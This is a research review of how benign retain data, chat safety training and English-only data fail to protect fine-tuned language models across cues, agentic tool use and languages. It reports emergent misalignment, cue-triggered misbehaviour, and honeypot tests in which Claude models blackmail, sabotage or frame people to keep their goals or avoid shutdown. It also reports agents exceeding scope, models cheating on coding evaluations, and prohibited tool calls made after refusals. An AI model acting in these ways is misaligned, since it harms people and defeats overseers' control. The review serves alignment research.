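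Average misalignment rates rise steadily with the share of insecure code, but rates on individual questions do not always do so. When a user offered GPT-4o one wish, the misalignment rate with the cue present fell over part of the range as the share of insecure code rose. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three mixing fractions, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. They also found that misalignment on other questions appeared abruptly above some threshold. They don't know why. A developer who reduces the amount of harmful data therefore cannot assume that every failure becomes rarer.

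The exact wording of the coding prompt mattered little. Misbehaviour rates also rose when the researchers put the question inside a web-application template or a fill-in-the-blank line of Python, and more moderately when a note described the user as a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern after training on insecure code. It also did so after training on bad security advice, where the cue was one few developers would think to test: a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

 

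Mai and Kaczér could not reproduce the insecure-code result on Qwen2.5-7B, where the coding prompt produced at most 2.4% misaligned answers. This is weak evidence against the result, because insecure code caused little misalignment in that model even without benign data.

### Chat training after the harmful training

A developer who discovers the damage late might try to repair it with benign data. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reported that a few hundred benign samples restore alignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 chat examples.

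After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary test, and 0.41% of its answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. With 100 answers to each of eight questions from three training runs, that is about ten answers in 2,400, all from two of the questions. The researchers stress that this rate is ten times the ordinary one, but the comparison is between about ten misaligned answers and about one. A test of 100 answers under the coding prompt would probably contain no misaligned answers.

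The result is also fairly encouraging about coverage, because chat examples without the coding prompt removed nearly all of the cued misbehaviour. The cued rate before this chat training was probably at least 25.0%, the rate found after training on a mix with 90% insecure code. Later training may work better than mixing because no harmful examples remain to reinforce the behaviour. The obvious drawback for a persona edit is that chat training that comes last can also weaken the new persona.

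Response length may explain part of such recoveries. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the model then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

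Rao and colleagues conclude that length largely explained the apparent rapid realignment, but their clearest evidence concerns the resistance to a second round, and the model still realigned somewhat when answers were matched for length. They also studied only one model and mainly one subject. Still, Dubiński and colleagues did not match the lengths of their chat and code responses, so length could be one of the features that separated the two. This problem is less likely to affect the recipe experiment because its safe and poisonous responses had the same form.

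*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the standard test questions also substantially changed the measured misalignment of two Qwen models. Adding a cue lengthens the question, so a fair test needs to compare the cue with a control sentence of similar length on a neutral subject.

### Where the split comes from

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training shifts a model's general tendencies and also ties the new behaviour to features of the training prompts, such as code templates. Benign examples counteract the general shift, because that shift would change the model's responses to them. They do little to weaken the tied behaviour, because they lack the features that trigger it. The model then behaves well in contexts like the benign data and badly when those features appear.

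The toy model of shared and specific shifts reproduces this pattern with one addition. Suppose each harmful example combines a topic with a kind of request, and its total shift is $s + x + y$, where $s$ is common to all prompts, $x$ belongs to the topic and $y$ to the request. Training requires this total to be 1. Each of $k$ kinds of benign request has its own specific part, which must cancel $s$. The sum of squares to minimize is then

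$$s^2 + x^2 + y^2 + k s^2$$

The topic and the request split the remainder equally, so $x = y = (1-s)/2$, and the minimum is at $s = 1/(2k+3)$. A new ordinary question shifts by $s$, or by $s + x = (k+2)/(2k+3)$ if it also mentions the harmful topic.

| Kinds of benign request | Shift on an ordinary question | Shift with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
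| 20 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

The cued shift never falls below 1/2, however many kinds of benign request the developer adds. These numbers show how a retain set can fix the model's behaviour on the ordinary test while barely improving it on the cued one, though they are not misalignment rates.

In the toy model, the cue matters even without benign data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tests whether this is true of real models. Saxena fine-tuned three models on bad medical advice alone, with a request in every prompt to put the reply between start and end tags. When the test questions included this request, Qwen 2.5 14B gave 22.8% misaligned answers, Llama 3.1 8B 13.0% and Gemma 3 12B 12.2%. Without it, the rates were 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.0%. Adding harmless medical examples without tags made little difference.

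Misbehaviour can therefore depend on cues even without benign data in the training mix. Dubiński and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone went from 20% misaligned answers to 65% when prompts evoked coding. It seems more likely that harmful training already ties some of the misbehaviour to its context, and that benign data then remove most of the rest.

Saxena's cue was unusually easy to learn, because every prompt contained the same sentence and every reply contained the tags. Paraphrasing the request roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. The separation between cued and uncued behaviour was also weaker for risky financial advice, where Qwen gave 16.25% misaligned answers without the cue and 40% with it. The finance and sports rates are rough, since they are all multiples of 1.25 percentage points, which suggests only 80 answers per condition.

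In other cases, benign data create a split between behaviour with and without a cue. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a stated evaluation criterion. Each example came with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the training mix was the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at 4.5%.

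Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. If the task and the special prompt always occur together, training can link the behaviour to either. Benign examples of the same task without the special prompt rule out the task, so the behaviour is linked to the prompt. Similarly, in the toy model, the topic's own part $x$ grows from 0.33 to 0.45 as $k$ goes from 0 to 4, but the total cued shift still falls because the common part shrinks faster.

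The rate under the special prompt depended on the kind of benign data. It was 9.7% with general instructions in place of similar tasks, and 6.0% with school mathematics. This complicates the design of retain sets, because the replay examples closest to the fine-tuning data strengthened the trigger most. The sizes of the differences are uncertain, because the training sets were small and Clarke and colleagues report each run at its worst point.

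### Benign requests that carry the cue

If the problem is that the cue appears only with harmful answers, a developer can add the same cue to benign requests. Mai and Kaczér tested this, and of the experiments here, theirs comes closest to varying the coverage of a retain set. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and added 1,080 benign examples. In their method, half of the benign examples are copies of the other half, with a sentence from the harmful prompts added and the answer unchanged. In one copy, for instance, a user mentions worrying security alerts and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from *Frozen*.

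The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when a test question followed a remark about the harmful subject.

| Benign data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Ordinary examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half of them, each included twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Copies with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Copies with a sentence from the harmful prompts | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

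The last four rows use the same number of benign examples, and the copies keep their answers, so neither quantity nor response length can explain the differences. The model still gave bad advice in about 93% to 99% of cases when users asked for it, so the extra coverage did not undo the narrow training.

Sentences from everyday chat accounted for most of the effect, although they were unrelated to the harmful subjects. Apparently the model mainly needed training examples in which a benign request follows a remark about the user's situation. A retain set made only of bare questions would contain no such examples. The subject of the remark still mattered in the tests, since after ordinary benign training a neutral remark drew only 1.1%, 1.7% and 11.7% misaligned answers in the three domains.

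The toy model gives a similar result. If a benign request appears both with and without the harmful topic, the topic's part $x$ must be zero. With four kinds of benign request, the cued shift falls from 0.55 to 0.17. The ordinary shift rises from 0.09 to 0.17, a drawback that Mai and Kaczér did not consistently find.

The experiments used one small model, and their test cues came from the same subjects as the added sentences. The method also depends on the cue appearing in the training prompts, where a developer can copy it, so it offers no protection against cues missing from those prompts.

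### How far this applies to a persona edit

All of the main experiments trained models on harmful behaviour. A benign persona may spread differently, and a judge that checks for harm would miss, for example, a warm tone in technical answers. Some evidence suggests that harmless traits also become tied to context. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, taught models to reply in French or in a playful style. When every training prompt included a fixed, irrelevant phrase, some of these traits weakened or disappeared without the phrase. In another setup, with Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. The study used one training run per condition.

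A developer editing a persona may want the model's behaviour to depend on context, with warmth in personal conversations and the old manner in technical ones. The risk is that the model learns to separate the two by a superficial feature. If the persona examples all mention feelings and the retained questions never do, a sad user who mentions their feelings while asking a factual question will get the warm persona. Mai and Kaczér's results suggest adding mentions of feelings to some retained questions, though none of these studies tested that on a warmth edit.

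None of these experiments used a KL anchor either. Dubiński and colleagues left it out because production training seldom includes one. The effect of Zhao and colleagues' anchor carried over between system prompts, so an anchor's effect might carry over better than that of mixed-in benign data. But an anchor computed only on ordinary chat would still not directly penalise changes under a coding prompt.

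Dubiński and colleagues consider benign data useful because it often removes misbehaviour from ordinary prompts and makes it rarer under cues, as long as developers do not treat a clean result on a standard test as proof that the misbehaviour is gone. Mai and Kaczér's security results support this view, since ordinary benign examples that were not designed to cover the cue reduced the rate of cued misbehaviour from 63.4% to 18.9%.

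## Agentic tasks after safety training on chat alone

In an agentic task, a model calls tools, which are programs for things like sending email, editing files or searching the web. It then reads the results and chooses its next step, often with nobody checking each step. A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two settings using identical prompts and found substantially more violations when tools were available, even for prompts the models had fully refused in text-only chat. In some cases a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway.

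In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trace blackmail and sabotage by Claude 4 models in tests to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. The gap was in the safety training data rather than in a retain set, since Anthropic was teaching the model good behaviour, not protecting it during a persona edit. In both cases, though, a developer samples some settings and hopes that the effect carries over to the others.

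### The test scenarios

The tests follow Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*. The model works as an autonomous agent in a fictional organization, usually with a strong goal in its system prompt, and can achieve that goal or avoid being shut down by doing something unethical. Researchers call such a test a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues average the results of three honeypots, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

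In simulations described in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. As of 2025, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, but real agents have since broken rules they knew about. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's servers even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

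### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or training for other skills might have generalized badly. The third possibility was that the safety training had gaps, so Claude never learned how to behave in these scenarios and fell back on tendencies from pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. They now think these gaps were largely responsible.

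The safety data makes this plausible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward that reflects people's preferences between replies. This chat data included no agentic tool use. It had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat.

Kutasov and colleagues also support their argument with experiments. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, as did adding 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before the chat training, which they left unchanged. They then applied reinforcement learning for harmlessness to several versions of a smaller model. If the safety rewards had been encouraging blackmail, behaviour should have become worse, but it kept improving, even in the version without the new data.

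This last result is good evidence against accidental rewards in the safety training, but it hardly tests the second explanation, because these runs used only environments that target harmlessness. A successful remedy also doesn't prove what caused the problem, since better safety data could have outweighed a bad influence from, say, coding. Anthropic's shorter account describes a run that fits the gap explanation better. Researchers applied a scaled-down version of the usual training, focused on alignment data, to a smaller model. Its misbehaviour fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more of the same data would probably not have helped much.

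Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesise that the model returns to pretraining tendencies. They suggest that Claude takes the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as AI characters in science fiction often do. To test this, they changed the AI's name in the research-sabotage scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though its rate as Claude was still quite high. This suggests that the name is a cue for the safety-trained behaviour, much as coding prompts were a cue for misbehaviour in the insecure-code models. The test does not show where Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour comes from.

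The stories are better evidence, because they resemble pretraining text and were not about blackmail or similar temptations. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which models reverted to tendencies learned in pretraining. It also found, according to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour. But stories about admirable AIs might improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the problem, so the hypothesis is plausible rather than established.

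### Near copies of the tests, and advice to users

Sampling the missing setting can close a coverage gap only partly. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over the three tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests and had the model respond. A judge model then selected about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

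Filtering the transcripts with the preference model that supplied the reward in Anthropic's usual training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, too, was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in this setting. A coverage gap can therefore affect the model that scores the data as well as the model being trained.

They then kept the scenarios but generated new responses with instructions added to the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still took the right action in every transcript, but it gave more of its ethical reasons. In one response generated without the added instructions, the assistant spends most of its analysis on its goals and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two, while in one generated with them,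 it explains why changing performance data would be falsification and looks for a proper way to object. With the best instructions, the misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the dataset grew to 85 million tokens.

Another dataset left out the agentic setting. In its conversations, a user asks for advice about a reasonable goal they could reach by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, says operations staff and leadership should be involved, and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response caused a blackout. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near copies.

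| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, right action | 30 | 15% |
| Near copies, right action with ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the prompts | not given | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | not given | 19% |

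The 1% rate for advice follows from the post's statement that rewriting the responses reduced the rate nineteenfold, but the post's introduction gives the rate as zero.

The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a method to measure its effect. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it, and answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Skipping the revision of the dilemmas made no clear difference. When the answers were left as first drafts, the rate stayed at 19%, almost no improvement, even though the prompts were of the same kind, so covering the right prompts is not enough if the responses are mediocre.

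Kutasov and colleagues infer that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning. That is reasonable, but rewriting an answer against the constitution can also improve its judgement, its tone and the advice itself. A cleaner test would keep each recommendation and delete only the explanation. The advice was also similar in subject to the tests, since both concern shortcuts that violate norms or oversight, but in the tests the model itself has the dilemma and the tools.

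### Results beyond the tests

Training on near copies of a test can lower the score on that test without improving much else. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this with a held-out automated alignment assessment that covers a broader range of failures, and found that training on near copies did not reduce misalignment there. On an older version of the assessment, the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of near copies.

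Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near copies of the test scenarios, almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on near copies, so its score is weak evidence that its behaviour had improved more generally.

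The published scenarios may no longer distinguish between current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with four newer models from three developers, and none took the harmful action. It used very few runs, but it reasonably concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Results may also depend on whether a model recognizes the test. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one version of this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

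### Tool definitions that the model never needs

An easier remedy is to make chat data look more like an agentic task. Kutasov and colleagues started with prompts on diverse topics, with a short system prompt or none. Most of the prompts contained a harmful request or an attempt to talk the model out of its safety training. The researchers left the user messages unchanged but added tool definitions, which describe the tools a model can call, and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so none of the new prompts was an agentic task.

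Kutasov and colleagues then trained an early version of Sonnet 4 by reinforcement learning on several mixtures. When the mixture included the new prompts, the model improved faster on the honeypot tests. They describe the gain as small but significant. In their introduction, they write that such training "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, but the experiment supports only the smaller claim. It measured how fast the model improved, which is weak evidence of where longer training would end. It also changed the tools and system prompts together, so the system prompts may account for most of the gain.

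The toy model of shared and specific shifts shows why a change of form might help when more topics do not. Suppose that safety training covers $k$ topics in each of $m$ forms, such as plain chat or chat with tool definitions. The change it produces in a prompt is $s + x + f$, where $s$ is common to all prompts, $x$ belongs to the topic and $f$ to the form. Training requires this total to be 1 for every combination it covers. The sum of squares to minimize is now

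$$s^2 + kx^2 + mf^2$$

At the minimum, $x = s/k$ and $f = s/m$, which gives

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 1/k + 1/m}$$

A prompt with a new topic in a new form receives only $s$, where 1 would be the full benefit of the safety training.

| Topics covered | One form | Two forms | Five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

If all the data is plain chat, covering ten times as many topics adds 0.02, while including a second form adds about 0.15. With data in only one form, the benefit in a new form never exceeds one half. The model probably exaggerates the effect of a second form, because it treats all forms as equally different and real agentic work differs from chat in more than its prompt format.

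The same method would be easy to apply to a retain set. A developer could copy existing prompts, add tool definitions and a realistic system prompt, and have the reference model answer the copies, without needing working tools or simulated results. This is similar to Mai and Kaczér's copied examples, but the reference model should write new answers because it may respond differently when it has tools. The copies would cover only the model's first response. They would contain no tool results, failed actions or long sequences of the model's own decisions, so most of the gap in trajectory coverage would remain.

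### What later training does to safety in agents

Persona edits usually come after safety training, so it matters whether safety in agentic tasks survives further training. Two studies got different results, and their designs explain much of the difference.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B made up a dose and entered it in the record. ToolEmu scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3.

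All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety from the start, and they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less safe after training for helpfulness. Plaut suggests that their developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agentic tasks. This supports Anthropic's diagnosis with evidence from other developers' models, although carelessness about a dose is a different failure from blackmail.

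Plaut therefore trained four of the models for safety first, on half of the tasks, and then for helpfulness on the same half. The method was direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two stored responses. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived on the other half of the tasks:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{A_{SH} - A_{H}}{A_{S} - A_{H}}$$

$A$ is the safety score after safety training only ($S$), helpfulness training only ($H$), or safety training followed by helpfulness training ($SH$). The measure is 0 if the helpfulness training erased the safety gain and 1 if it did no damage, and it averaged 0.84. When safety training came second, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would make the safety gains look more durable than they are.

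Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained three Qwen models and a Llama model to answer harmless factual questions with a search tool, and rewarded correct answers. The models' safety had come from their developers' general instruction tuning. After the search training, the models still refused harmful requests about as strongly as the originals, with refusal scores of 92.5 against 91.8 for Qwen and 97.1 against 96.2 for Llama.

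A developer who checked only refusals would have missed the harmful search queries. When a simple cue led the trained models to search before they could refuse, the safety of their queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama, compared with the original models. The original models more often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. The trained Llama model also sent many harmful queries without the cue.

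| | Plaut | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety training | On agentic tasks, as part of the study | The developers' general instruction tuning |
| Later training | Preferences for helpful responses on the same tasks | Rewards for correct answers found by searching |
| Safety test | New tasks from the same benchmark | Harmful requests, with and without a cue to search |
| Result | 84% of the safety gain survived | Refusals held, but searches became much less safe under the cue |

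In Plaut's experiment, safety training, later training and testing all took place in the same setting. In the search experiment, the later training taught the model a skill that the earlier safety training had probably not covered. These results fit the view that safe behaviour lasts better in settings where the model learned it, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. The search experiment used harmful requests and an adversarial cue. Its rewards also favoured queries that closely match the request, which discourages the model from rephrasing a harmful one. The two goals in Plaut's experiment also conflicted, since gains in safety generally came with losses in helpfulness.

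The standard objective Yang and colleagues give for this kind of training already includes a KL penalty, but only on the fine-tuning inputs. Those inputs are harmless questions, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain how the model searches after a harmful request.

Yang and colleagues restored the lost safety without adding harmful requests to the training data. They found a direction in the model's internal activations associated with harmful queries, then penalized movement along it whenever the model began a search. They needed 600 harmful requests to find this direction, and they tested the fix with the same cue that had revealed the problem. Still, the result suggests that a developer who can identify a behaviour inside the model may be able to protect it in a setting the training data doesn't cover.

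### Whether to sample the setting or teach reasons

If advice in chat can improve behaviour in agentic tasks, a developer may prefer to teach reasons that apply in many settings instead of sampling each setting. The main evidence for this approach comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose 3 million tokens of advice matched 85 million tokens of near copies and did better on the broader assessment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also supports this approach. In one comparison, two models had the same training data for 95% of the compute, and for the rest one of them trained on health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The paper reports that this kind of training improved behaviour well beyond the training data.

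*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current alignment methods focus mostly on plain language models and are unlikely to generalize to agents. It also cites a case in which standard training from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Khursheed and colleagues, who trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One constitution gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from a rule to favour America. The choice of constitution made little difference. On the agentic misalignment tests, the models trained on the first two constitutions took harmful actions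 somewhat more often than the original model, and the model trained on the third did so about as often.

Khursheed and colleagues then trained two of these models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. In some runs, about a quarter of each training step consisted of single-turn questions about the constitution, with rewards for answers that followed it. This closely resembles a retain set made only of chat. Some of the questions were about not gaming a metric, but the models cheated on new coding tasks as much as they did in runs without the questions. This was a severe test, because the training rewarded the very behaviour the questions were supposed to prevent, whereas a retain set normally has to prevent only side effects. Khursheed and colleagues note that multi-turn agentic examples, or more data, might have worked better.

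After the same coding training, the models with character training still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on single-turn text tasks. Some of what they learned in chat therefore persisted there, even though it gave no protection against cheating in the coding environments.

Kutasov and colleagues varied how much ethical reasoning the training responses contained, while Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons given in the constitution behind the responses. A constitution that grounds honesty in American interests also gives a poor reason not to blackmail someone. In one transcript from Anthropic's tests, a model justifies blackmail on the grounds that being shut down would stop it serving American interests. Khursheed and colleagues also used a single 20-billion-parameter model and ran training once per constitution, so small differences between the three resulting models mean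 little.

The evidence therefore does not justify leaving agentic tasks out of the data in the hope that training on good reasons will generalize to them. Kutasov and colleagues combined constitution documents, better chat responses and more varied environments, and found that the gains added up. They also say that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Gains from documents may not always last. They persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness at Anthropic, but Khursheed and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some effects of similar training disappear when a model is later trained for other capabilities.

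### What carries over to a retain set

A retain set can preserve only what the reference model already does. Claude Opus 4 often chose blackmail in the tests, so a KL anchor on its responses to similar scenarios would have helped preserve the blackmail. Before adding agentic prompts, a developer needs to check whether the reference model's behaviour on them is worth keeping. If it is not, those prompts belong in safety training, with better responses written by the developer.

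A gap in safety training also has different consequences from a gap in a retain set. If the hypothesis about pretraining is right, a model with no safety training for agentic tasks falls back on tendencies from pretraining. A persona edit starts from a model that has already had its safety training. Leaving agentic tasks out of the retain set does not remove what the model has learned about them, but the edit could change that behaviour unintentionally. After a warmth edit, an agent is more likely to go along too readily with a risky instruction than to resort to blackmail, though none of these studies tested a warmth edit.

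The finding about prompt form applies better to retain sets. The chat prompts in Anthropic's experiment already covered diverse topics, yet the model improved faster when some of them had tools and fuller system prompts. A retain set with thousands of chat topics could likewise have too little variety in form. The result for near copies applies to testing, because if a developer adds variants of an agentic test to the retain set, a good score on that test is weak evidence of performance on other agentic tasks. The developer should therefore keep at least one family of agentic tasks out of the retain set for testing.

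The lesson about reasons applies mainly to the persona examples, because the reference model supplies the retain responses. A developer making a model warmer could include examples in which the assistant is kind to a worried user but explains why it will not act without checking. In the metformin task, that would mean acknowledging the user's worry and asking for the new dose. Adding the task to the retain set would help only if the reference model already asks for the dose. If it makes one up, as Qwen 2.5 7B did, training on the retain set will preserve that mistake.

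## Whether English retain data protects other languages

Developers often collect both persona examples and retain prompts in English, although people will use the model in many languages. They need to know whether a change trained in English carries over to other languages, and whether English retain data prevents unwanted changes there. No published work seems to compare English-only and multilingual retain data for a persona edit, so the nearest evidence comes from safety training and unlearning.

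### Why an edit may travel further than its protection

If languages behave like the settings in the toy model of shared and specific shifts, training on blunt English replies also makes Polish replies blunter, because part of the change is common to all languages. Adding English retain prompts may not prevent this, since training can fit them with a correction that applies only in English.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes conflicting findings about how much languages share representations inside a model, with some studies concluding that models process other languages through representations biased towards English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured how much the assistant persona overlaps across languages in Qwen3-32B. In each of 31 languages, they recorded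 the model's internal activations while it answered as itself and while it played other characters, and defined the difference between the two averages as an "assistant axis".

Cosine similarity with the English axis (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Little of this range is due to noise, since two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.97 and two Swahili ones had 0.89. Similarity was generally lower for languages that are rare on the web, but Chinese, which is common, reached only 0.62.

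The difference in behaviour was much smaller. Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the assistant persona while it answered harmful requests in nine languages. Pushing along each language's own axis made the model give harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English axis. A change along the English axis can apparently have nearly its full effect in other languages, even those whose axes differ considerably from it.

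The evidence on refusals is weaker for low-resource languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines an earlier claim that one internal direction controls refusal in every language, and notes that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the evidence for it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English representation of harm, though this evidence is correlational.

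### Changes trained in one language

Emergent misalignment transfers across languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* reports training Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on insecure text in English. Misalignment appeared in all eight test languages, including Hausa and Yoruba, and was stronger in those whose internal representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction. Milder traits can also transfer. In *Personality Vector* (2025), personality changes learned from English dialogue had the intended effect when merged into a Korean and a Chinese model.

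A persona may also transfer only in part. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) tested a Socratic persona, which should answer briefly and ask questions back, on ten prompts in each of seven languages. The model asked questions on six Spanish prompts, three English prompts and no German or Portuguese prompts, but its replies averaged under six words in every language. The paper partly attributes this to syntactic distance, which is an odd explanation for Portuguese because it is so close to Spanish. With ten prompts per language, the gap between three questions in English and none in German or Portuguese could easily be chance. Still, a developer who checked only reply length would have concluded that the whole persona had transferred.

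In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used harmless training data, which makes their study more like an ordinary persona edit. They translated 1,000 English examples into eight languages and fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time. They gave each model 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in its training language. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models complied with before and after fine-tuning.

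| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |

In the last row, the model became less safe in English and safer in Hindi. A model that becomes safer in English and less safe in another language is more worrying for a developer who tests only in English. Training Gemma-3-4B in languages other than English generally lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese.

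The study did not test English-trained models in other languages, so it cannot show how far an English edit spreads to them. It also used unusually strong updates, but in a gentler run Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%. The results come mainly from models of at most four billion parameters, and the effects varied so much between models that none of these numbers would predict another model's results well.

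### Protection trained in English

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) provides the best comparison of English-only and multilingual safety data. The study took versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that had been modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and trained them to prefer refusals over harmful answers, using 2,889 examples per language in up to 12 European languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers. The rarer languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

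| Training data | 8B, English | 8B, rarer languages | 70B, English | 70B, rarer languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 59.0 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| English only | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Six common languages | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

English data alone gave the 70B model most of the protection it got from training on all 12 languages, but the English-only version still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. With all 12 languages, those rates were 1.5% and 0.7%.

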